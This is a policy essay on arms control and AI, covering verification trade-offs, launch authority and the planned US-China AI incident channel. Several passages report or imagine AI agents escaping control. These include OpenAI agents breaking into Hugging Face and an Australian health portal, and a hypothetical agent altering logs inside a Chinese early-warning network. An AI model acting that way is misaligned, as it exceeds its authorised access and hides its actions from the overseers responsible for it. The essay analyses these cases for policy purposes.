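"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) describes two requirements for a deal. Inspections must make it likely enough that cheating will be noticed (transparency), and they must not reveal so much about the inspected state that the other side is better off attacking or building more arms (security). Sometimes no set of inspections can meet both requirements.

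In their model, one state might secretly build a weapon while another watches. A simplified form of the condition for honouring the deal, which counts the next period as heavily as the present one, is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the rival can offer for honouring the deal, G is what the cheater would gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying to build it. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

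Suppose that λ is 0.2, S is 5 and k is 1. If the weapon is worth 20, the deal holds only if the rival detects at least 50% of attempts. If the weapon is worth 25, the rival has to detect at least 75%. If it is worth only 10, the deal holds even if the rival detects nothing. States therefore don't need inspectors to give up a weapon they hardly want, so military usefulness and visible compliance are not really separate explanations.

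Now suppose the weapon is worth 20, and spies and satellites would detect 30% of attempts. Inspectors could raise the detection rate to 50%, but raising it above 40% would reveal too many military secrets to the rival. The two governments would then make no deal, although both would be better off with one.

Coe and Vaynman use Iraq as an example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein thought the United States would use them to help overthrow him. Other governments could not be sure from the limited inspections that he had stopped for good, and their doubt contributed to the 2003 invasion.

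They are less convincing on the naval limits between the world wars. They call these the most successful arms control of the period, because spies could reliably verify the construction of large warships without inspections. But Downs and colleagues cite historians who found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and that the battleship *Yamato* was 95% heavier than announced. Perhaps spies could count battleships but not estimate their weight, so that even a weapon hundreds of metres long was only partly visible.

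AI is much harder to inspect than a battleship. A drone that waits for an operator's approval before attacking can look the same as one that does not, and a software update can turn one into the other. An inspector who read the code could tell them apart, but might also learn how to defeat the drone. Inspecting early warning software carries a similar risk, because a rival that knew exactly how it classified missiles could design a missile to fool it.

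AI can also help with inspections, for example by searching satellite images for undeclared sites. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains that this may not make agreement easier, because a state can use what it learns from monitoring to gain a military advantage. Software that detects more cheating might also find more military targets.

### Why the ban on biological weapons has no inspectors

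States have strong reasons to agree on biological risks, but also strong reasons to refuse inspections. No government wants terrorists to release a disease, which could cross any border. Screening DNA orders makes a country safer even if its rival does nothing, as in the first payoff table. These shared interests help explain why the Security Council adopted resolution 1540 unanimously, and why China and the United States have separately issued similar warnings about AI.

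Inspections are different because they would harm the company or army whose secrets the inspectors saw, while everyone would benefit. Coe and Vaynman expect small activities that resemble civilian ones to need the most intrusive monitoring, and a biological weapons programme can be both small and hard to tell from vaccine work.

Commercial secrets do not always prevent weapons inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets inspectors into private factories, but allows owners to cover equipment and papers unrelated to the treaty. Because an army needs tonnes of a nerve agent, inspectors can track large quantities of listed chemicals without looking into every room. But a laboratory can grow a dangerous stock of bacteria from a small sample, so inspectors would have to see more in biology to be equally confident.

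AI may make the ban on biological weapons harder to verify. If it allowed smaller teams to develop these weapons, inspectors would need to visit more sites. They might also want to see what a laboratory had asked its AI models, which would reveal much of its research. These problems don't weaken a state's reasons to support the ban, so the ban and the deadlock over verification can both last for decades.

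### Scoring the cases

The table compares the five explanations across five AI risks. A case counts as an agreement if China, Russia and the United States have all publicly accepted a specific limit on themselves. Progress towards an agreement, such as experts' success in describing autonomous weapons, does not count.

| Risk | Have all three accepted a limit? | Promise is cheap | Older norm | Third party threatens all | Little military use | Compliance visible without exposing secrets |
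|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch authority | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| AI in early warning | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI-aided biological weapons | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Autonomous weapons | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Pace of AI development | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| **Total error** | | **0.5** | **1** | **2** | **1** | **2.5** |

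Each explanation's total is the sum of the absolute differences between its entries and the outcomes in the second column, with "yes" counted as 1, "partly" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. An explanation that matched all five cases would score 0.

Many of the ratings are debatable. Launch authority gets only "partly" for an older norm because the nuclear taboo is about using the weapons, not about who or what decides to use them. Biological weapons get "partly" for a promise that gives up little because the Soviet Union, which presumably saw a use for them, secretly kept a large programme. Development gets "partly" for visibility because large data centres are hard to hide but, as Bucknall and colleagues note, methods for verifying how anyone uses the chips inside are at an early stage.

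The explanation that fits best is that governments give up little by promising human control. But if so, they should be willing to put the promise in a treaty, and Perry World House finds that they have made no formal commitment. No nuclear-armed state voted for resolution 80/23 either. A government can readily make a promise in its own words and still resist one that lets other states demand proof.

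The other explanations each fail to account for a different case. States disagree about whether autonomous weapons need new rules, even though an older norm already applies, since the law of armed conflict requires armies to spare soldiers who surrender. A common threat from terrorists does not explain the promises on launch authority, because there each government mainly fears mistakes by its rivals or itself. The claim that states agree to give up systems with little military use does not explain why the Soviet Union built both Perimeter and its biological weapons.

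Visible compliance is the worst of the explanations at predicting which states make which promises. It does better at explaining why states haven't agreed on verification. None of the five cases has an agreed system of checks, and checks would expose secrets in all of them. States probably decide whether to make a promise based on the payoffs, then decide whether to let anyone verify it based on how much exposing their secrets would harm them.

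Uncertainty, which none of the five covers, may matter most for the pace of AI development. War on the Rocks argues that great powers will be reluctant to limit AI while they do not know what military advantages it will bring. They cannot yet fill in the numbers in the payoff tables. A government that accepted a limit might later find that it had given up little, or that it had fallen permanently behind.

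Five cases can support only a weak conclusion. If coin tosses decided each explanation's "yes" or "no" for every case, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one of the five explanations would match four or more cases, and about a 15% chance that at least one would match all five. The cases are also not independent, since launch and early warning involve the same nine states and often the same diplomats. And if someone rated the biological promise "no" instead of "partly", the explanation based on how little a promise demands of states would only tie with those based on an older norm and little military use.

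This reasoning can also become circular, because the easiest evidence that a promise required little sacrifice is that states made it. There is separate evidence for launch authority, since no government has announced a plan to let AI order a nuclear launch. For other risks, historians may need budgets and military plans that are still secret.

### Blinding lasers as a test

An agreement that predates modern AI is a fairer test of the explanations, because they were not based on it. In October 1995, the parties to the CCW adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons. It forbids states to use lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, or to transfer them to anyone. China, Russia and the United States have all joined.

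States now discuss autonomous weapons in the same forum, under the same consensus rule. The rule alone therefore cannot explain why those talks have produced no binding limit.

States gave up something by making this promise, but fairly little. A Chinese manufacturer was already offering a portable laser that could damage eyes, and the US Army had been developing a laser system that it cancelled around the time of the conference. But armies kept the lasers they valued more, such as those that measure distance or guide bombs. The protocol does not cover blinding that is incidental to legitimate uses of lasers, including attacks on optical equipment, and it does not ban making or storing blinding lasers.

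Permanently blinding a soldier also had limited military value, since an army can dazzle him temporarily or use an ordinary weapon. Some generals may have disagreed, especially about lasers that could disable a pilot. It also helped that the laws of war had long prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Campaigners and the Red Cross applied that principle to blindness before most armies had bought blinding lasers.

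The protocol has no inspectors, and a laser's purpose is not always obvious from its appearance. If states had to be able to verify compliance before agreeing to a ban, this one should have failed. Coe and Vaynman's model can still account for it, because states can tolerate a low chance of detecting a weapon that is worth little to them. Scoring the protocol as a sixth case would not change the ranking of the five explanations, but it is not a random choice, since it is famous for having succeeded.

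Campaigners often cite the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent for banning autonomous weapons before they spread. The ban shows that states can act early, but is a poor guide to what they will do about a weapon they badly want. A drone that keeps fighting when an enemy jams its radio link is much more useful than a laser that blinds one soldier. States might more readily agree to an early ban on a narrow class of weapons that few armies want.

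### Does a cheap promise achieve anything?

A critic could call the whole consensus empty if states promise only what they would do anyway. That would be right in the first payoff table, where both governments keep humans in charge with or without an agreement. Downs and colleagues strengthen the objection with the example of the Montreal Protocol on gases that destroy the ozone layer, citing economists who found that the treaty largely put into writing cuts that polluters were ready to make voluntarily.

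*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), whose view Downs and his colleagues were criticising, gives reasons to think such commitments still matter. It argues that a commitment changes what other states expect, gives officials a rule to follow, and can be the start of more serious work. The paper is about treaties, which governments often spend years negotiating. A sentence from a summit involves far fewer officials and has no legal force, so its effects are likely to be weaker.

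A promise could reassure a rival in the assurance game. With an advantage of 1.5 from automating, a government that sees a 40% chance of its rival keeping humans in charge will automate. If a promise raised its estimate to 60%, it would keep humans in charge too. But a government planning to automate would make the same promise, because it gets 3.5 if it automates alone and only 1.5 if both do, so a rival learns very little from hearing it. A promise is more convincing if the government has given something up to support it, for example by passing a law that a later president could not repeal alone.

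Promises may also restrain later governments. Chayes and Chayes argue that officials normally follow an existing rule because reconsidering it takes time, and that anyone who proposes to break it "bears a heavy burden of persuasion". The American policy on nuclear decisions survived the change from Biden to Trump, but perhaps only because nobody wanted to change it.

Their example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences. They expected a violation to provoke a much more hostile response than building the same defences without a treaty. The United States left the treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice, as its terms allowed. The treaty had lasted 30 years, and its notice period meant the American decision was public in advance, but it could not stop a government determined to leave. The promises on AI have no notice period, so a government could drop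 them without telling anyone.

A loose agreement can also give later negotiators wording to start from. The Seoul text reused the 2022 sentence from Britain, France and the United States, but neither American nor Chinese accounts of the talks in late 2026 repeated the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons.

The best reason for states to promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons while that is easy is that it may become harder. If AI became much more reliable, or leaders came to fear that they had only five minutes to respond to an attack, automating the launch itself might start to appeal to them. Governments will find it easier to agree on a rule before they want to break it, and an official who later wanted to automate launches would have to argue against a public commitment. This is enough to reject the claim that the promise achieves nothing, though it falls well short of proving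 that states will keep it. Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can measure how well states generally comply with their agreements.

### Where rivals might cooperate next

Rivals have sometimes helped make each other's weapons safer. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs in the early 1960s for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The United States had a reason to share them whatever the Soviet Union did in return, because Americans were safer if nobody could set off a Soviet weapon without permission. The early devices were also simple enough to explain without revealing other secrets.

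Bucknall and his colleagues look for similar opportunities in AI safety research. They consider four risks of working with a rival: it could advance dangerous AI in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to sabotage shared systems. They compare four kinds of work and find that research on verification and common protocols looks less risky than shared infrastructure or joint tests of AI models.

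Protocols are the easiest to agree on because they mostly contain what both sides already know. For example, two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident without showing each other any code. Agreeing on definitions is shallow cooperation in Downs's sense, but states still lack common definitions for human control.

Verification research could help with the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Bucknall and his colleagues point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The sensors could reveal large military movements, and every country knew in advance how much detail they would show. An AI equivalent might confirm how much computing power a company had used without revealing what it had built. A dishonest partner could still hide a flaw in a jointly designed tool and later use it to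 fake compliance, so Bucknall and his colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

Studying biological risks together is harder because tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon rely on information that governments keep secret. States would therefore struggle to cooperate on the danger they agree about most easily. The paper compares only the risks of cooperation, not the benefits, and a safe project might have little benefit.

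Perry World House thinks AI in nuclear systems may offer more room for agreement than other AI or nuclear questions. It argues that armed forces take years to adopt new technology, so an agreement made now would still apply to systems they had not finished building. This is its reply to the common objection that AI changes too fast for diplomats to keep up. Private companies also developed much of the technology, and governments can refer to the companies' published testing standards without opening secret programmes. The point about testing standards is more convincing for ordinary military software than for early warning, where the data and the tests are secret.

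## Which diplomatic arrangements could make the agreement hold?

The most useful arrangement governments could realistically make is a channel for quickly explaining AI incidents to each other. It needs no inspectors, and the United States and the Soviet Union built similar links during the Cold War. China and the United States agreed to set one up in September 2026, but they have not said publicly what counts as an incident or who will answer. Checking whether a rival keeps people in charge of its nuclear weapons is much harder and only partly possible.

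### What China and the United States have set up

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials from both countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint text. In their separate accounts, the Americans mentioned concern about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. There was no second round before Biden left office, although the talks may have helped prepare the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons that he and Xi agreed to in Lima six months later.

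The Trump administration restarted the talks through a different part of government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade negotiations, discussed AI in New York in September 2026. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue and said it took place under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

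Days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, each government published its own version of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The texts otherwise match almost word for word, so they are better evidence of agreement than anything the two governments have published about military AI since Lima.

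The difference in names would matter only if somebody exploited it. For example, an official who did not want to report a fault in an ordinary drone could claim that the drone was not superintelligent. A one-line definition would prevent that.

Both texts include a promise of another exchange in or by November. The officials set a date for it separate from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, although the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the promise to refer to that meeting. According to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, the next round was due on 27 November, and the two teams were still working out the agenda and participants. As of early December, neither side is known to have published a result or confirmed that the round took place.

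On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also confirmed the plan for a direct alert channel.

### What counts as an incident?

Bessent has said that the channel is for national security incidents, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. That leaves a lot of room. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, three analysts suggest three different definitions:

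- Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country.
- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would include both accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks with AI.

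In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. If the platform had been Chinese, Triolo's definition would have required a call to Beijing, but Chan's might not have, because nobody was hurt and nothing essential stopped working.

None of the three clearly covers bad information. War on the Rocks mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between China and the United States during the American operation against Iran in the spring of 2026, although no agent had escaped and no computer was under attack. If such a report led one side to raise its alert level, the other would want to know why, so the definition should probably include any AI error that changes what nuclear or conventional forces do.

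A broad definition would produce more calls, but that need not be a problem if most are routine. A government could send minor notices in a fixed format and reserve urgent calls for incidents that affect warning systems, weapons or essential services.

Governments also have to learn about incidents before they can report them. Triolo points out that both governments would need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents to them. Without such rules, a company in California could lose control of an agent, and the American duty officer could honestly tell Beijing that he knew nothing about it.

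### Who would answer the call?

Neither government has said who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. Sisson adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

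Earlier channels between China and the United States have a poor record. For hours after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided in April 2001, senior Chinese officials did not take the American ambassador's calls. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then Biden's senior adviser on Asia, said that crisis calls to China had rung in an empty room. In February 2023 the Chinese defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that it said was spying.

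Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University blames the Chinese chain of command for slow replies. Quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), she says that no one in the system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer". If she is right, better equipment will not help, and China would have to authorise a duty officer in advance to take a few limited steps, such as confirming that a message had arrived and asking for technical details.

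In August 2022 China also cancelled several sets of military talks to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. A dispute over tariffs could likewise disrupt an AI channel attached to trade talks. CBS News reported that the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months in September.

Encouragingly, China and the US have resumed the talks on safety at sea that China cancelled in 2022. Officers from both countries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, reviewed how each side had followed their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and agreed on an agenda for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026). In September the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication. Using that military channel for AI incidents involving weapons would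 make sense, since neither Bessent nor He commands any weapons.

A warning can also reach a government without reaching the people who need it. In January 1995 Russian radar operators thought a scientific rocket launched from Norway could be an American missile, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but nobody had passed the notice on to the radar crew.

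### What earlier channels achieved

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one letter from Nikita Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach John F. Kennedy in translation. The two governments agreed on a direct link the following year. The first hotline was a pair of teleprinters, not the red telephone shown in films, and the link has carried text ever since. Text gives translators time to work and leaders time to think before replying, and it leaves a record.

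The hotline proved useful in the Middle East war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, by mistake, the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the aircraft were going and why, so that the Soviet fleet nearby would not take them for an intervention in the war. An AI channel would have to do something very similar by letting one side explain an alarming move before the other responds.

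The governments used the hotline again during the October 1973 war, but the United States also raised the alert level of its nuclear forces to warn the Soviet Union against sending troops. A channel can correct a misunderstanding, though it can't do much when a government understands its rival correctly and wants to frighten it.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 regulated how American and Soviet warships behaved around each other. The ships had been harassing each other, and some had collided. The navies agreed to keep their distance, to signal their intentions and not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at each other's ships. Their officers met every year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common, though in 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or where they could sail, which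 is partly why both navies could accept it.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. Unlike the hotline, the centres were for routine messages between officials, including advance notice of missile tests. The New START treaty alone generated more than 25,000 notices. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents, and in October 2016 Barack Obama used the link to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election, according to War on the Rocks. Daily use kept the equipment working and the staff in practice. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise argues that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking".

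Lonergan's article in War on the Rocks treats the new American-Chinese arrangements as confidence-building measures of this kind, since they set no limits on AI and nobody enforces them. The article is cautiously optimistic because of the Cold War record, but notes that governments can easily drop such measures. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Even a withdrawal like this can be useful to other governments, because the sudden end of a routine serves as a warning.

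Fixed message formats, round-the-clock staff and annual reviews should also work for AI, but attribution will be harder. A captain in 1972 could see which country's ship had cut across his bow, but an AI agent may run on rented servers in a third country and belong to a company that doesn't know the agent has escaped. Two admirals also couldn't settle the matter between themselves, because much of the relevant technology belongs to private firms.

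### What experts propose

Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai set out the most detailed plan for the two countries in *Advancing human control of military AI*, which Brookings published in September 2026. Both take part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. According to AsiaOne, neither government has publicly endorsed their proposals.

Sisson would allow only humans to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or its most important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from deciding on nuclear use or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words for different degrees of automation.

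These rules would leave each government free to order such a cyberattack itself. The rules would therefore be weaker in a crisis, because a country that found an intruder in its warning network would still have to consider that somebody had sent it on purpose. A promise not to attack each other's NC3 at all would be more reassuring but harder to get, because intelligence agencies want to know what is in those networks, and the victim can't easily tell spying from preparation for an attack.

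Jiang's definition could work between China and the United States, but Russia has rejected the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements. An agreement that included Russia would have to describe the required actions without that phrase.

One way to do so is to go through NC3 function by function. The nuclear powers could agree, for example, that a person must compare data from two kinds of sensor before a warning goes to a leader, that a person must choose the response, and that people must authenticate and carry out the order. They could leave maintenance and logistics to each government. In 2015 the P5 published a glossary of nuclear terms, which China had coordinated. The glossary took years and avoided the hardest disputes, but it shows that the five can negotiate definitions.

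A joint P5 statement on AI would be quicker. The five could adopt the Lima sentence, which commits them to no more than each has already promised. Britain, France and Russia would then be committed to the same wording as China and the United States. This weaker wording could replace the broader promise that the three Western governments made in 2022, so those governments would need to restate that promise alongside it.

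Governments can also act without a foreign partner. In a *fail-safe review*, a government examines its own forces for ways someone could use a nuclear weapon by mistake or without authority. An American panel under the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick carried one out in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to do the same. A review could ask which software handles the warning data, and whether officers can still see what the sensors reported if that software fails. Because the results stay secret, even a government that trusts no other could conduct one. Its rivals would learn only that the review had taken place, and could not verify anything else it said about the review.

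The research institutes put more weight on openness. In 2020 a SIPRI team led by Vincent Boulanin recommended that states explain their policies on AI in nuclear forces, work together on AI safety problems and agree on specific limits. In a 2023 study for the European Leadership Network, a group of former officials and experts, Alice Saltini urged the P5 to discuss which uses of AI in NC3 carry the most risk. She and Yanliang Pan later proposed borrowing a method from civil nuclear safety, in which the regulator sets a maximum probability for a serious accident and the operator must show that its plant stays below it. The main attraction of this approach is that it doesn't assume a person in the loop is enough. Perry World House would start from the testing standards that AI companies already publish.

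Publishing national policies is the easiest of these measures. The policies would be easier to compare if every government answered the same few questions, such as who must confirm a warning and whether AI may rank the options a leader sees.

### How could anyone check?

Satellites could count missile silos and submarines, but they can't show whether an officer read the data before approving an alert. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding Bessent described. Four methods could each provide some evidence of compliance.

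| Method | What it would prove | What it could not prove | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What the government claims its rules are | That crews follow them | Little, if the questions are general |
| Demonstrations of procedure | That crews can carry out the human steps | That they would do so in a war | Timing, staffing and some equipment |
| Physical separation | That software at the inspected site cannot fire a weapon without a person | That other sites are the same, or that warnings are sound | Layout, and possibly weak points |
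| Exchanges on testing | That both sides know how to look for certain faults | That either side uses the tested software | Test methods, and perhaps the failures that worry each side |

A declaration is useful even though a government can lie in it, because other governments can compare it with later evidence. Suppose a state declares that two officers must confirm every warning, and a defector's account or a leaked manual later indicates that one officer and a computer program do so. Other governments can then ask the state to explain the contradiction.

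Foreign officers could watch a demonstration in which a crew authenticates a mock order and refuses a faulty one. The host would choose the crew and the day, so the demonstration would show only what its forces can do.

Physically separating launch equipment from AI is the most promising check on launch. The circuit that fires a missile could pass through a switch that a person has to turn by hand, with no data cable connecting the launch equipment to any network that runs AI. Inspectors could examine the switch and trace the cables without reading any code, and a software update could not undo the arrangement. However, inspectors might miss a hidden radio link, and the host would worry that they had learned how to disable the site. A government might therefore show them a training site built to the same design, which would be safer for the host but weaker evidence of how the real launch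 sites are wired.

Separation does not help with early warning, where the purpose of AI is to handle the data. Testing is more relevant there, but demonstrating very low error rates takes a great deal of it. If software classifies 300 independent simulated alarms without a mistake, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate on such alarms is below about 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000. Showing in the same way that the chance of an accidental launch is below one in 10 million a year would take about 30 million years of operation without one. Engineers would instead have to estimate that chance from tests of each component and assumptions about how the components fail together, and a rival could dispute those assumptions. None of these tests would show how the software handles an attack that looks different from the simulations.

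Governments could also exchange *hashes*. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A government could give its rival the hash of its approved warning software, and an inspector could later recompute it to check whether the file was the same. The rival would learn almost nothing about how the software worked, but it would also not know whether the software was any good or whether the warning centre was running that file. Warning systems also need frequent updates, and the rival would learn from each new hash that something had changed.

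These methods could make a promise about launch authority fairly believable at a few sites. For the software that shapes what a leader sees, governments will probably have to settle for declarations and discussions about testing. Those measures fall some way short of the fifth level of agreement, at which states accept a means of checking.

### An AI agent in a warning network

Suppose Chinese and American warships are facing each other near Taiwan. Data from a Chinese early-warning radar become unreliable, and technicians find an AI agent copying files and altering logs in the network that carries the data. The agent might be the start of an American attack, an experiment that escaped from a company, the work of criminals or another state, or faulty Chinese software.

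The times in the table are invented.

| Time | Without a working channel | With a working channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0:20 | Chinese officers cannot tell who sent the agent | Beijing sends a short notice, and an American duty officer confirms receipt |
| 0:40 | China moves mobile missile launchers out of their bases as a precaution | China does the same, and tells Washington why |
| 1:00 | American satellites detect the launchers, and the United States puts bombers on alert | The United States keeps its bombers where they are and asks its AI companies to search for a missing agent |
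| 1:30 | China detects the bombers and treats them as confirmation of an attack | An American company finds the agent, stops it and supplies records that match the Chinese logs |

In the first column, nobody has done anything reckless. But after 90 minutes each government has real evidence of the other's preparations, and finding the agent's owner might no longer be enough to calm them.

The content of the US reply matters more than its speed. Suppose Chinese officers at first see a 30% chance that Washington ordered the intrusion. A guilty government would probably deny it too. If it would do so 90% of the time, and an innocent one always would, a denial would lower the officers' estimate only to 28%. Stopping the agent and supplying matching records would be much stronger evidence of innocence. If an innocent United States could do both in time in half of all cases, and a guilty one would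 do so in only 5%, the estimate would fall from 30% to 4%.

But if no such evidence arrives, the estimate rises to 45% under the same assumptions. A channel could therefore make things worse when the agent belongs to a third party and the United States has nothing to hand over. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance how long a search normally takes and by requiring companies to keep records that let them trace their agents quickly.

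China might also decide not to call, because doing so would reveal to its most dangerous rival that a radar was not working properly. China could leave out which radar, but the United States might guess. The side that has lost an agent has a stronger reason to call first, because it wants to avoid retaliation for something it did not intend. This is a reason to require companies to report a missing agent to their own government at once.

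Jiang warns that one country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country could mistake the response for an attack. A hotline run by people can't interrupt an exchange that lasts a few seconds, so it would need to be paired with a rule that defensive software may block an intruder but may not strike back without a human decision.

### Who should be in the room?

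| Forum | Nuclear-armed states present | What it could deliver | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and the United States | 2 | An incident channel, shared definitions, exchanges on testing | Russia |
| China, Russia and the United States | 3 | Rules among the states with the largest arsenals | AI is not yet on the agenda |
| P5 | 5 | A joint statement, a glossary, common questions for national policies | India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan |
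| UN General Assembly | 9 | A principle for all states, regular debate, pressure to report | No power to make nuclear-armed states comply |

The two-country forum is the only one with an agreed channel for AI incidents, and its members are the two leading developers of AI. Russia, Britain, France and others are outside it, so they could see the same false alarms and have no one to ask about them. The dialogue on nuclear risks that China, Russia and the United States promised in Shenzhen could take up the function-by-function list, if the war in Ukraine doesn't end the talks first.

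India and Pakistan need an arrangement of their own, because missiles could cross their border in a few minutes. They already exchange lists of nuclear sites every January. But when India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022, it took two days to acknowledge the mistake publicly. Pakistan complained that India had not notified it immediately. AI was not involved in that launch, but an agreement to report any accidental launch at once, whatever the cause, would cover launches caused by AI without requiring either government to admit to using it.

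China supports both direct talks with the United States and multilateral governance of AI. In September, its foreign ministry was asked whether dialogue with the United States would be enough for global AI governance. The ministry said it was willing to keep talking but that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China also supported stronger multilateral governance of military AI in a joint statement with the Netherlands, reported in World Journal's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理*. This approach lets Beijing keep an incident line with Washington while criticising American opposition to UN rules.

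Non-nuclear states have good reasons not to leave the matter to the nuclear powers. The NPT obliges its members to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, and many non-nuclear members see talks about safer command systems as a way for the five recognized nuclear-weapon states (the P5) to make their arsenals look respectable. Russia said in 2025 that the nuclear powers should discuss AI among themselves first, but the P5 have been meeting on nuclear issues since 2009 and have not yet produced a common text on AI.

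Some of these states also host parts of the missile-warning system. Pine Gap, a joint base in central Australia, relays data from American satellites that detect missile launches, and a radar in Greenland is there to detect missiles coming over the Arctic. An AI fault at either site could contribute to a war, and an enemy would have a reason to attack both. Runaway AI agents are just as likely to cross the networks of countries without nuclear weapons. One of OpenAI's agents has entered an Australian government health data portal, according to VOA.

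The nuclear powers can fairly reply that 193 governments can't operate a hotline, and that no state will explain the weaknesses of its warning system to all of them. But very little of what non-nuclear states ask for requires either. China and the United States could publish their definition of an incident, let other countries send warnings through their hotline, and report each year how many alerts they exchanged and how long answers took. Australia and Denmark could go further by requiring clear answers about AI at the sites they host as a condition of hosting them.
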